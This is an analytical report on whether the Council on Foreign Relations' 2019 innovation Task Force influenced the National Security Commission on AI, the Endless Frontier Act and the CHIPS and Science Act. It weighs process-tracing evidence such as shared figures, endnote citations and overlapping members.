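# The influence of the Council on Foreign Relations' 2019 innovation Task Force on the National Security Commission on AI and US legislation

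## The 2019 report, the later policies and how influence can be tested

In September 2019 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organization, published a report on how the United States could keep its technological lead over China. Twenty executives, investors, academics and former officials signed it. They wanted far more federal money for research, more scientists and engineers, faster use of new technology by the military, and a technology alliance with friendly countries. Over the next three years similar ideas appeared in the reports of a national commission on artificial intelligence, in a Senate bill and in a large law on science and semiconductors. It is hard to establish whether the 2019 report helped to cause this resemblance, because other people were making similar proposals before and during those years.

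### Who wrote the report

CFR takes no institutional positions on policy. It sponsors Independent Task Forces, which deliberate in private and are solely responsible for what they publish. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Innovation and National Security* (2019) states that members endorse the "general policy thrust" of the text but may disagree with particular findings or proposals. They sign as individuals, not for their employers.

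James Manyika, then chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, and William McRaven, a retired four-star admiral, chaired the Task Force, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) press release of 18 September, *Absent a New National Strategy, the U.S. Risks Losing Its Edge* (2019). Adam Segal, then director of CFR's digital and cyberspace policy program, ran the project and wrote the report. Other members included Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, the investor Reid Hoffman, Eric Lander of the Broad Institute and L. Rafael Reif of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Six of the twenty members signed additional or dissenting views, including one in favor of more money for the Energy Department's national laboratories.

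Under these rules, Schmidt's signature on the report shows that he accepted its general direction, but not that he supported any particular budget figure, let alone that he first came across the idea there.

### What the Task Force argued

The Task Force started from the decline in federal spending on research and development, which fell from 1.2 percent of gross domestic product in 1985 to 0.66 percent in 2016. The end of the Cold War and the budget cuts after the 2008 financial crisis both hastened the decline. Business spending on research and development rose from $70 billion in 1980 to $300 billion in 2016. But companies put most of their money into later-stage development, and the Task Force held that only government would pay for basic science too large and risky for any single firm. In 2015, the federal government supplied less than half of the country's basic research funding for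 the first time since the Second World War.

China was closing the gap with the United States. Its research spending had risen by an average of 18 percent a year since 2000, and the Task Force expected China to become the world's largest research funder some time after 2030. The members backed the Trump administration's measures against Chinese cyber espionage and intellectual property theft and thought some export controls and investment restrictions necessary, but they considered these measures secondary. "Slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it," they wrote. They also warned that broad tariffs were raising costs for American technology firms and alienating allies.

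The Council on Foreign Relations' *Keeping Our Edge* (2019), a short overview, lists the four pillars of the Task Force's strategy: funding, talent, technology adoption, and technology alliances and ecosystems. The Task Force called for larger federal research budgets, with extra money for universities and "moonshot" programs aimed at national problems. To build talent, it proposed scholarships in science and engineering and easier immigration for skilled graduates. The technology adoption pillar concerned the Defense Department, which the Task Force thought was too slow to buy what the private sector had already developed. The alliance would bring together an initial ten to fifteen countries to coordinate export controls and agree on common policies for emerging technologies. The whole strategy was to be carried out within five years.

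The Task Force's headline number is in its funding pillar, which asked the White House and Congress to raise federal research funding from 0.7 to 1.1 percent of GDP. In 2018 dollars, that meant going from $146 billion to about $230 billion a year, an increase of roughly $84 billion, or 57 percent. The members called 1.1 percent the "historical average", although the report is inconsistent about the historical peak. The foreword puts it above 2 percent in the 1970s, and the introduction puts it at 1.86 percent in 1964. The target does not depend on either peak. It is useful for judging influence because one can check later documents and budgets against a specific number.

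### Three later policies

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body of 15 commissioners, chaired by Eric Schmidt. Congress created it through Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018, thirteen months before the Task Force published its report. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, work began in spring 2019. The commission published an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and the final report in March 2021. The commissioners included draft legislative text with their recommendations so that Congress could act quickly.

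Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Endless Frontier Act in May 2020. The bill would have given $100 billion over five years to a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research outside medicine. It never became law under that name.

The CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022. It combined money for semiconductor manufacturing in the United States with larger authorized budgets for science agencies, including the NSF.

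Congress normally pays for a program in two steps. An authorization permits the program and sets a ceiling on what the government may spend on it. An appropriation supplies the money, usually a year at a time. Congress can authorize billions for an agency and then appropriate much less, or nothing. The Task Force came across a small example in its own research. The OPEN Government Data Act of January 2019 required agencies to publish their nonsensitive data in machine-readable form but came with no funds for the work. Because the 1.1 percent target refers to actual funding, only appropriations could bring the country closer to it, though an authorization might show that Congress had accepted the Task Force's argument.

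### What would count as evidence of influence

People who run think tanks admit that they can prove little about their influence. John Hamre, who headed the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared contested credit for a policy to a paternity dispute, except that no DNA test can settle it. The website On Think Tanks quotes his remark from Murray Weidenbaum's book on Washington think tanks. Weidenbaum concluded that no think tank is as influential as it claims to be.

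Donald Abelson, a Canadian political scientist, has spent much of a career studying how to assess think tanks' influence. Abelson's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* examined institutes in the United States and Canada and, according to Western News, found that some had played an important role but that press visibility was a poor guide to which ones had. *Think Tanks by the Numbers* reports that the head of one Canadian think tank told Abelson that measuring its impact was "virtually impossible", while directors facing donors tend to claim a great deal of influence. Abelson's remedy is to separate outputs (publications, testimony and media appearances) from outcomes (the decisions policymakers make), since no number of outputs amounts to an outcome. Abelson still accepts that think tanks can have influence, and elsewhere credits the Brookings Institution with helping to create the national budget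 system and mentions CFR's War and Peace Studies as critical work for policymakers.

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, distinguished three ways to measure influence: asking participants who mattered ("attributed influence"), comparing what a group wanted with what it got ("preference attainment"), and following a decision step by step through the record ("process tracing"). Dür found shortcomings in all three. For example, participants may remember themselves as more influential than they were, and a group can get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to the group.

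Process tracing has the clearest rules for weighing a single piece of evidence. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests, building on earlier work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether a hypothesis must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

| Test | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It gains a little support | It loses a little support |
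| Hoop | It survives, without confirmation | It is dead |
| Smoking gun | It has confirmation | It is weaker, but survives |
| Doubly decisive | It has confirmation, and its rivals are dead | It is dead |

Doubly decisive evidence is rare in practice, according to the evaluation guide BetterEvaluation. Mahoney points out that when the underlying facts are in doubt, a hoop test or smoking-gun test becomes no stronger than a straw-in-the-wind test.

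Applied to the Task Force report, this literature suggests six questions.

One test is whether an idea appeared first in the Task Force report, which was published on 18 September 2019. This is close to a hoop test. If NSCAI or a senator had already published a proposal by then, the report cannot be its source. NSCAI's July 2019 report is early enough to contain such proposals. The cutoff is not quite exact, because the Task Force held roundtables in five cities and outsiders read its drafts, so ideas could have spread before publication. Passing the test proves very little, because everything Congress did in 2020 or 2022 came after the report, including what it would have done without it.

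A shared call for more research money is weak evidence of influence because so many people were making it. A shared sum, an unusual institution or a peculiar phrase is stronger evidence. Later work on process tracing, which Collier summarizes in a 2019 addendum, treats this as a matter of degree and expresses it with Bayesian probability. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the influence were real than if it were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill's drafters would call for more research funding with probability 0.95 if they had absorbed the Task Force report and 0.90 if they had never opened it. Finding that call in the bill multiplies the odds of influence by 0.95/0.90, or only about 1.06. An odd detail with a probability of 0.30 under influence and 0.01 without it multiplies the odds by 30. Even a specific match, however, shows only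 that two texts are related, not who took what from whom.

Similarities between the Task Force report and later policies may come from a common source. The political scientist John Kingdon, in a 1984 passage reproduced on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, described policy ideas as floating in a "primeval soup" of researchers, congressional staff and interest groups, where they fade, return and recombine over years. The name of the Endless Frontier Act, for example, echoes *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which the presidential science adviser Vannevar Bush argued for federal research funding, and which the Task Force also discussed at length. On semiconductors, the Task Force pointed to a January 2017 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The statute that created NSCAI had already required the commissioners to examine research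 investment, the workforce and international cooperation, so an overlap between NSCAI's chapter headings and the Task Force's pillars is almost no evidence of influence.

The Task Force may still have had some influence even where an idea came from an older source. Rival explanations can both be partly true, as Collier's addendum notes, drawing on the political scientist Sherry Zaks. The Task Force could have made an old idea more prominent or more respectable, and for some proposals that is the most influence anyone could claim for it.

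Documented contact, such as a shared member, a briefing or a meeting with a legislator's staff, shows how an idea could have passed from one group to another. Without any contact, influence would be less plausible, although anyone could read the report on CFR's website. Contact alone is still weak evidence of influence. Schmidt belonged to both the Task Force and NSCAI, and he could have carried ideas in either direction or brought the same opinions to both. A record of what somebody passed on, and of what the recipient then changed, would be much stronger evidence.

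One way to test the report's influence is to count how often later documents cite it. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, counted citations across about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. They found that when government bodies cite policy documents that draw on scientific research, they cite those from think tanks more than those from any other kind of organization in the study. They also found that congressional committees favor think tanks aligned with the majority party, which suggests that a citation often reflects existing agreement. A citation proves that somebody knew of a report, but little more unless it credits the report with a particular proposal.

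A missing citation is even weaker evidence. Snider argues in *Think Tanks' Dirty Little Secret* that think-tank authors face strong pressure to claim credit but little pressure to give it, partly because their reports have no section that reviews earlier work. Bills normally have no footnotes, so the lack of a citation to the Task Force would mean more in a heavily annotated commission report than in a statute.

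**Would the policy probably have happened anyway?** The Task Force had direct influence if a later text or decision would have been different without its report. The other five questions matter only insofar as they help answer this one. We can't observe what would have happened without the report, but we can look at the direction policy was already taking. In 2018, Congress rejected President Trump's proposed cuts and passed the largest increase in research funding in nearly a decade, so some further growth after 2019 was likely even without CFR.

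Comparing what the Task Force recommended with the policies later adopted cannot show whether it had influence, because groups sometimes get what they want without doing anything. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) examines this possibility by surveying interest-group leaders in eight European polities, including leaders of organizations that hardly lobby. The best evidence would be a bill whose content changed after its drafters encountered the Task Force's work, with a memo or an interview explaining the change. Failing that, a judgment about what would have happened without the Task Force has to rest on how many other pressures favored the same policies, and how strong they were.

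## The proposals compared, text by text

The Endless Frontier Act most closely matches the Task Force report on funding for university research. The Task Force had suggested almost exactly the sum that Schumer and Young put in their bill eight months later. NSCAI's proposals most closely match the report on training more scientists and engineers, keeping foreign graduates in the country and bringing technical staff into government. But the Task Force did not invent most of these ideas, and some were nearly twenty years old by 2019.

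The table sets out the main proposals. The Congressional Record (2020) has the full text of the bill as Schumer introduced it on 21 May 2020. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and a green card allows a foreigner to live and work in the United States permanently.

| Subject | Task Force, 2019 | NSCAI, 2020–21 | Endless Frontier Act, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research money | Up to $20 billion a year for five years for universities; total federal research at 1.1 percent of GDP | AI research funding that doubles until it reaches $32 billion in 2026 | $100 billion over five years for a technology directorate at the NSF |
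| Student support | 25,000 undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 graduate fellowships | The same numbers, plus 500 postdoctoral positions | At least 1,000 undergraduate, 2,000 graduate and 1,000 postdoctoral awards |
| Training for government | U.S. Digital Service Academy | United States Digital Service Academy | None |
| Green cards | For STEM master's and doctoral graduates | For STEM doctoral graduates with a job offer | None |
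| Allies | One technology alliance of ten to fifteen countries | A "coalition of coalitions" | Partners from allied countries may join research consortia |
| Regions | One sentence on technology corridors | Regional innovation clusters | $10 billion for ten to fifteen technology hubs |

### The $100 billion for university research

The Council on Foreign Relations Task Force asked federal and state governments to invest up to $20 billion a year in universities for five years, or up to $100 billion in total, for research on critical technologies. Schumer and Young also proposed $100 billion over five years, but their annual funding would have risen from $2 billion in fiscal year 2021 to $8 billion in 2022, then $20 billion, and $35 billion in each of the last two years.

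The two sums cover slightly different things. The Task Force expected the states to contribute, while the senators' money was entirely federal. The Task Force also meant its money for universities, whereas the directorate could give grants to nonprofit organizations and pass funds to other federal agencies. Universities would still have received much of the directorate's money, because only they could run the new technology centers, alone or at the head of a consortium. Two groups could also easily arrive separately at a figure as round as $100 billion over five years, so the matching total would be weak evidence of influence if the proposals had nothing else in common.

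The two proposals would also have funded similar things. The Task Force said the university program should pay for research, scholarships and fellowships, "fabrication and test-bed facilities", and financing for start-ups. Schumer and Young set aside minimum shares of the directorate's proposed $100 billion budget for counterparts to all four. At least 35 percent would go to university technology centers for research and prototypes, 15 percent to scholarships, fellowships and similar student support, 10 percent to "test beds and fabrication facilities", and 5 percent to helping universities move inventions from the laboratory to the market. Another 15 percent would go to research in other parts of the NSF, and the bill left the remaining 20 percent open.

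The wording is closest on test beds, which are facilities where researchers and companies try out new technology under realistic conditions. The proposals differ most on start-ups. The Task Force wanted financing for them, while the bill's 5 percent would go to universities, which could spend it on competitions for entrepreneurs, mentoring, off-campus space for young companies, or support for researchers not yet ready to seek commercial investors.

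The lists of technologies also overlap heavily. The Task Force named seven fields for its moonshots: AI and data science, battery storage, semiconductors, genomics and synthetic biology, 5G, quantum information systems, and robotics. All seven fit somewhere among the bill's ten "key technology focus areas", which also include disaster prevention, cybersecurity and materials science. But lists like these were common by 2019, so the overlap adds very little evidence that the Task Force influenced the bill. The Commerce Department, for example, was already drafting export controls for a group of technologies that included AI, robotics and biotechnology, as the Task Force noted.

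It is harder to judge how much the rest adds. The two texts agree on the total, the five-year period, the main recipients and the four components, which is more than chance would usually produce. But these matches are not all independent evidence, because anyone who decides to spend $100 billion on technology research at universities will almost inevitably want to fund students and equipment, and probably some way to bring the results to market. The texts are probably related, but Senate staff could have read the Task Force report or heard the same plan from somebody who had also advised the Task Force. Schumer had already outlined a plan of this kind in a speech in November 2019, so the report had less than two months to influence it.

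The senators' $100 billion also corresponds to the smaller of the Task Force's two funding requests. The larger was an $84 billion increase in federal research funding, and an extra $20 billion a year would have covered about a quarter of it. By the Task Force's figures for 2018, that $20 billion would have raised federal research funding from 0.7 to about 0.8 percent of GDP. Even the bill's peak of $35 billion would have raised it to about 0.87 percent, well short of the 1.1 percent target.

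### What the senators added and left out

The most distinctive part of the Endless Frontier Act is the institution it would have created, and the Task Force proposed nothing like it. Schumer and Young wanted to rename the NSF the National Science and Technology Foundation and give it a second deputy director to run the technology directorate. The Task Force named the NSF among several agencies that should request larger budgets for basic research, and it suggested special multi-agency subcommittees for its moonshots.

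The senators also wanted the directorate to work like the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that funds high-risk research. Program managers could choose which projects to support, with or without consulting outside scientists. The Task Force admired DARPA too, but its advice concerned buying technology, not how the NSF should award research grants. It wanted the military services and other agencies to imitate Cyber Fast Track, a DARPA project that gave quick contracts to unconventional suppliers, and to get from proposal to contract in thirty days on average.

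The bill would also have authorized $10 billion for the Commerce Department to support ten to fifteen regional hubs in places with promising assets that had not yet become leading technology centers. Federal money could have covered up to 90 percent of a hub's budget in 2021, with the limit falling to 75 percent from 2024. The senators justified the program with the finding that five major cities had produced more than 90 percent of the growth in innovation jobs over fifteen years. The Task Force's nearest equivalent is a sentence about bolstering "technology corridors" outside Boston and Silicon Valley, in places such as Dayton, Ohio, and Huntsville, Alabama. It comes at the end of a passage about linking American companies with technology centers abroad, and the Task Force attached no budget to it. NSCAI later supported regional innovation clusters too, but on a far smaller scale. Federal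 Budget IQ (2021) lists $200 million for them in a table of the commission's spending requests.

Schumer and Young's bill sets a minimum of 1,000 undergraduate scholarships, 2,000 graduate fellowships and traineeships, and 1,000 postdoctoral fellowships. The Task Force wanted far more awards, most of them for undergraduates. The bill also does not provide for green cards or a service academy, or set a target for research as a share of GDP. If Senate staff did work from the Task Force report, they used the paragraph on universities, ignored most of the rest, and took the design of the directorate and the hubs from elsewhere.

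### Where the 25,000 scholarships came from

NSCAI repeated the Task Force's scholarship numbers. The Task Force had called for a "twenty-first-century" version of the National Defense Education Act, the 1958 law that expanded science education after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The new act would support up to 25,000 competitive undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 graduate fellowships in STEM subjects.

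*The Talent Competition* (2021), NSCAI's detailed plan for one chapter of its final report, also asks Congress for a new National Defense Education Act. Under the act, the NSF would create 25,000 undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 doctoral fellowships. The plan adds 500 postdoctoral positions and yearly stipends of $40,000 for undergraduates and $70,000 for graduate students, and it estimates the cost at $7.2 billion over five years. The act would also pay for after-school programs, summer courses and teacher training, which the Task Force's version did not include.

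The two identical numbers attached to the same proposed law were probably copied, but the original is much older than the Task Force report. The National Academies' *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* (2007), a study of American competitiveness that first appeared in 2005, recommended 25,000 new competitive four-year undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 new graduate fellowships every year. The Task Force kept the word "competitive". A related paper on security, the National Academies' *Science and Technology Issues in National and Homeland Security*, had already called for a new National Defense Education Act "for the 21st century", with graduate fellowships, traineeships and loan forgiveness for undergraduates, all of which the Task Force also recommended.

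The idea goes back further than 2005. In 2001 the commission on national security led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a National Security Science and Technology Education Act. A bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP) quotes the plan, which called for scholarships and cheaper loans for science students, loan forgiveness for those who entered government or military service, and money to train science and math teachers. In January 2006 the Association of American Universities proposed a *National Defense Education and Innovation Initiative*, which it wanted fully in place by 2008, the fiftieth anniversary of the original act.

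By that time the argument for more science graduates had its critics. The National Academies' *Gathering Storm* included a box on the arguments of skeptics, who pointed to a surplus of life scientists with doctorates, high unemployment among engineers, and layoffs in information technology after the dot-com crash.

The endnotes of the Council on Foreign Relations report cite the AAU initiative, but only in connection with research spending after Sputnik. They cite neither *Gathering Storm* nor the Hart-Rudman commission. A reader could easily mistake the 25,000 scholarships for a new proposal.

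NSCAI could have found the numbers in the Task Force report, in *Gathering Storm*, or through somebody who knew either one. *Gathering Storm* proposed 25,000 scholarships a year, but the Task Force report gave the number without saying whether it was annual. NSCAI planned 25,000 over five years, or about 5,000 a year. Someone who had read only the Task Force report could have made that change without realizing, as a reader of *Gathering Storm* would have, that it cut the program by four-fifths. This slightly favors the Task Force report as the immediate source, but the evidence is weak, since NSCAI may simply have wanted a cheaper program. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) describes the new act in its chapter on talent without giving either number.

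### The digital service academy

The Task Force has a better claim to be the source of the academy proposal. It asked Congress to establish a U.S. Digital Service Academy, which would select students through competition and congressional appointment, as the military academies do, and give them full scholarships. Students would specialize in subjects such as AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology. After graduation they would typically serve five years in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or civilian departments.

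NSCAI proposed a United States Digital Service Academy in its second-quarter recommendations for 2020, according to its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020). Each group also proposed a companion program on a military model. The Task Force wanted a Reserve Officer Training Corps for advanced technologies, and NSCAI wanted a National Reserve Digital Corps.

Again the idea is older than the Task Force's report. Its endnote on the academy cites a March 2017 article in *Foreign Policy* by Mark Hagerott and James Stavridis, who argued for a "National Cyber Academy". NSCAI, however, used the Task Force's name. Two groups could have arrived at that name independently, since the U.S. Digital Service was already a federal technology team and "service academy" is the ordinary term for a school like West Point. Even so, the two academies also share a purpose, and the Task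 Force published its version first. Of all NSCAI's proposals, this one most plausibly came from the Task Force, whether the commission's staff read the report or Eric Schmidt brought the idea with him.

### Green cards, allies and AI research

The Task Force asked Congress to "staple a green card to an advanced diploma" for foreign students who earned a STEM master's degree or doctorate at an American university. It put the phrase in quotation marks, apparently because it expected readers to recognize it. NSCAI's version covered only doctoral graduates who had a job offer in a STEM field and posed no security risk. NSCAI acknowledged that similar proposals had received bipartisan support.

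NSCAI's conditions are closer to those of *Gathering Storm* than to the Task Force's. *Gathering Storm*, the National Academies' 2005 report, suggested giving foreign students with new doctorates an extra year in the country to look for work, and an easier path to residence if they found a job with an American employer and passed a security check. The Task Force required neither a job offer nor a doctorate. NSCAI also wanted to double employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000 a year, which the Task Force did not recommend. Both groups supported a visa for entrepreneurs, but the Task Force did so by endorsing an existing bill, the Startup Act, which would have admitted 75,000 founders a year.

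The two groups differed more on allies. The Task Force wanted the State and Treasury Departments to build a single alliance, and suggested starting with Japan, India, Israel, Germany, Estonia and the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance would work out norms for cyberspace and AI as well as joint export controls. In October 2020 NSCAI set out a "coalition of coalitions" strategy of working through multiple international efforts at once. Coordinated export controls were also an old proposal, since the National Academies' security paper had recommended a new framework for agreeing on them with close allies. The resemblance between the two groups' proposals on allies is so general that it is hardly evidence of influence.

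NSCAI and the Task Force measured research funding differently. In early 2020, NSCAI recommended that the government double its spending on AI research outside defense, which was just under $1 billion in fiscal year 2020, according to the January 2021 draft. In its final report, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, NSCAI called for continued doubling until spending reached $32 billion in 2026. Five doublings of $1 billion give $32 billion, so the commissioners apparently started from the existing AI budget. They did not need the Task Force's figures, which started from total research spending as a share of GDP.

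### Other reports of the time

Many of the Task Force's other proposals were already in print by September 2019, as its endnotes show. The Center for Data Innovation had called for a national AI strategy in December 2018, and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had published an innovation agenda in January 2019. The Task Force's idea of placing fifty top engineering graduates a year with senior officials came from Amy Zegart and Kevin Childs, who had described it in *The Atlantic*. Senators Mark Warner and Marco Rubio had proposed the bill for an Office of Critical Technologies and Security, which the Task Force discussed as a way to coordinate policy.

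More reports on similar themes followed in late 2019, from the Aspen Cybersecurity Group, the Reagan Institute and the Center for a New American Security. They came too late for the Task Force to use, but NSCAI could have drawn on them for its main recommendations, as could the Senate bill's drafters. In early 2020, a Senate aide who wanted arguments for more research money had at least four recent reports to choose from, all making much the same case for competing with China.

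## People, dates and citations

Seven weeks after the Task Force published its report, NSCAI mentioned the idea of a U.S. Digital Service Academy and cited the Task Force for it in an endnote. This is the best documentary evidence of the Task Force's influence. The evidence on the Endless Frontier Act is less direct. Two Task Force members, Eric Schmidt and Rafael Reif, advised Schumer while he was preparing the bill, but they may have given the same ideas to both him and the Task Force.

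### Schumer's draft of November 2019

The Council on Foreign Relations released the Task Force report on 18 September 2019. NSCAI released its interim report on 4 November, according to an exhibit list that the privacy group EPIC (2020) prepared for a lawsuit against the commission. Schumer spoke at an NSCAI conference on 5 November. He and Young introduced their bill on 21 May 2020, and Representatives Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher introduced the House version the next day, according to AAU's *Summary*. The four presented the bill to the public on 27 May, according to Ambrose's *Lawmakers Propose Dramatic Expansion of NSF to Boost US Technology* (2020).

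The Task Force report therefore came before all of these, but it preceded Schumer's speech by only 48 days. In *Schumer Floats Proposal for Major New Research-Funding Entity*, Thomas (2019) reports that the senator described a "discussion draft" for a new body, provisionally named the National Science and Technology Foundation. The body would spend $100 billion over five years on research in fields such as AI, quantum computing, robotics and 5G, at a time when the entire NSF budget was $8.1 billion a year. Schumer also wanted it to pay for "test-bed type facilities" and to support undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The draft thus already contained, by early November, most of the features that the Senate bill shares with the Task Force's university program.

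The draft was also older than the speech. Schumer said he had already shown it to people and it "had gotten a lot of support". He claimed some backing from people very close to President Trump and to Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader. Forty-eight days is enough time to copy a budget figure from a new report, but it is tight for both writing a proposal and showing it to people in Washington. In June 2020 the American Mathematical Society's *Re-imagining the National Science Foundation* (2020) described the congressional offices as having worked on the legislation "for a long time", with advice from scientific societies and university leaders.

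A dated copy of the discussion draft would greatly help in tracing the $100 billion figure. If Schumer's staff wrote the figure down before 18 September, they did not get it from the published report, though they could have heard it from someone who had read the Task Force's drafts.

In November the proposal's supporters had not settled on a structure, but the idea then was a "subsidiary" of the NSF that would have its own board of directors and work with DARPA. By May this had become a directorate inside the NSF, and the bill included $10 billion for regional hubs, which do not appear in Thomas's account of the speech. Neither change brought the proposal closer to the Task Force report.

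A third change brought the legislation closer to the Task Force's proposal, which had meant its $100 billion for universities. In November, Schumer listed companies alongside universities as recipients of the money, but in the bill, companies would take part mainly as members of consortia led by universities. However, the university leaders whom the congressional offices were consulting presumably wanted this change regardless of what the Task Force had proposed.

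### Eric Schmidt

Schmidt is the only person on both the Task Force's list of 20 members and NSCAI's list of 15 commissioners. NSCAI's advisers included a Raj Shah, probably the Raj M. Shah who belonged to the Task Force and sent comments on its report.

The clearest link between the Task Force and the bill is Schumer's statement to the NSCAI conference that he had received input on his proposal from Schmidt. Schmidt had just signed the Task Force report, which had the same five-year total as Schumer's plan. But Schumer did not say what Schmidt had told him, or when. Schmidt could have passed on the Task Force's figure, suggested the figure to both the Task Force and Schumer, or talked to Schumer about how to organize the new body without mentioning a budget.

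Schmidt was not passing on an official figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In the commission's *Interim Report* (2019), published the day before the speech, the commissioners wrote that they were not yet ready to propose investment priorities "attached to dollar figures". But Schumer asked the audience to send him ideas through NSCAI, so Schmidt and his staff had an open invitation to suggest changes over the following months.

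The Task Force and NSCAI also knew many of the same people. The Task Force held a teleconference with members of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and NSCAI developed its model of an AI workforce with the same board. In the acknowledgments of the Council on Foreign Relations report, Adam Segal thanked Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. NSCAI cited Brown and Singh's study of how China acquires American technology. Ideas could have passed between the two groups without going through Schmidt, and both groups could have heard the same ideas from the same outsiders.

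### Rafael Reif and MIT

Reif, then president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the other possible link. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that Schumer consulted him while drafting the bill. But Reif may have been working on these ideas before the Task Force published anything.

MIT News' *Reif, Zuber attend signing of CHIPS and Science bill*, which is MIT's own account, dates the university's work on the science part of the law to late 2018, most of a year before the Task Force report, and credits Reif's ideas with helping to shape the bill. If this is right, Reif or his colleagues could have been the common source of the bill and the Task Force report.

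MIT has an interest in claiming credit for a law that increased science budgets. It published this account in 2022, nearly four years after the work supposedly began, and the article gives no details of what MIT did in 2018. The article is better evidence that MIT was involved early than that any particular idea started there.

The record of what Reif wanted in early 2020 is clearer. On 26 February, three months before the bill, he told the House Ways and Means Committee that "one promising proposal" was a new NSF directorate that would operate more like DARPA, according to MIT News' *President Reif testifies before Congress on U.S. competitiveness*. Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, had promoted the same idea to the House Intelligence Committee two weeks earlier. The directorate is a central feature of the bill and has no counterpart in the Task Force report. Reif also asked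 for federal support for students and postdoctoral researchers in key fields, and for ways to move ideas from the laboratory to the market more quickly. The bill includes both, but not the immediate green cards he requested for foreign students with American doctorates.

Still, Reif was probably not presenting the plan as his own invention when he called it "one promising proposal". Schumer had publicly described his NSF subsidiary more than three months earlier, and Reif may have been supporting a plan that was already well advanced. He could also have helped to design it in private.

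Reif endorsed the bill in *Is the 'endless frontier' at an end?*, an op-ed published in The Hill on 1 June 2020. As an example of how universities could bring inventions to market, he described The Engine, which MIT had started to give young technology companies private funding, work space and technical help. The bill's money for mentoring and off-campus space would pay for similar support. Reif also argued that the United States would succeed by "training harder and running faster", which is close to the Task Force's line about outpacing China. He did not mention the Task Force. Op-eds have little room for acknowledgments, but a member who saw the bill as a result of the Task Force's work would have had a good reason to say so. The omission counts slightly against the report's influence.

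David Goldston, who directed MIT's Washington Office, is a less prominent link but perhaps a more direct one. Segal said he was "especially grateful" to Goldston for his comments and close readings of the Task Force's drafts. According to MIT News, Goldston had previously coordinated the Natural Resources Defense Council's dealings with the federal government.

Goldston's role in the bill is uncertain. He attended the signing ceremony in August 2022, and MIT's article on the event names him together with the MIT economist Jonathan Gruber, "who also helped shape aspects of the bill". The quoted phrase could describe both men or only Gruber. If it describes both, Goldston commented on drafts of the Task Force report and also helped shape the bill. Even then, his comments would be evidence that MIT influenced the report, not that the report influenced Congress.

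According to the same article, *Jumpstarting America*, a book by Gruber and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson, caught the attention of policymakers who worked on the bill. In Schumer's announcement of the bill, posted on SUNY Poly's website, the mayor of Rochester, New York, cited the two economists' finding that the city had the greatest potential in the country for high-tech job growth. This makes Gruber and Johnson a more plausible source for the regional hubs than the Task Force, which gave the subject a single sentence.

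The later careers of two other people might also look like evidence of influence. Eric Lander, a Task Force member, became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2021. Pat Gelsinger, who ran the software company VMware in 2019, became chief executive of Intel, also in 2021, and Intel stood to gain a great deal from federal money for semiconductor factories. Gelsinger was never on the Task Force, though Segal thanked him for his input.

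These appointments are weak evidence of the Task Force's influence. Both men started their new jobs after Schumer and Young had introduced their bill, and Lander left the White House about six months before the CHIPS and Science Act became law. Lander had led a major research institute and did not need the Task Force to tell him that science budgets mattered. Any head of Intel would have wanted semiconductor subsidies. CFR also recruits prominent people for its Task Forces, so it is unsurprising that some later held powerful positions. Evidence that Lander or Gelsinger had used the report in his new job would be much more persuasive.

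### Who cited the report

NSCAI's staff read the Task Force report soon after it came out. At least five of the 239 endnotes in the commission's interim report cite it. Four of these use the report mainly as a reference work, on the following subjects:

- the small share of women and minorities in science and engineering
- the roughly 400 AI-related majors that Chinese universities were creating in 2019
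- the danger that the United States would lose its lead in AI if it failed to compete for foreign talent
- the effect of a new investment-screening law on Chinese money in Silicon Valley

The remaining endnote cites only the Task Force report. It is attached to a sentence in which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) noted that "some" had proposed the digital academy and an officer training program for advanced technologies. NSCAI first recommended an academy itself in the second quarter of 2020.

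The endnote is nearly conclusive evidence that NSCAI got the idea for an academy from the Task Force. It shows that the commission knew of the Task Force's proposal and credited the Task Force with it months before making its own recommendation, whereas the similarity of the names alone could have been a coincidence. Schmidt may have raised the idea himself, with the endnote added later as a reference, but even then the idea probably came to NSCAI from the Task Force. NSCAI might still have recommended an academy if the Task Force had never suggested one. Noting that "some" had proposed an academy is not an enthusiastic endorsement, and Hagerott and Stavridis had published their plan for a cyber academy in 2017.

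On other subjects, NSCAI went directly to older or more specialized sources. It cited Amy Zegart and Kevin Childs's article in *The Atlantic*, which the Task Force had also cited, for the idea of a technology fellowship for recent graduates. Zegart also advised NSCAI, so the commission did not need to learn of the fellowship from the Task Force. On immigration, the commissioners said they would examine proposals from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

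NSCAI's endnotes on research funding matter more, since funding was the Task Force's main concern. None of them cites the Task Force. For its figures on the decline in federal research spending as a share of GDP, NSCAI cited a budget database from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

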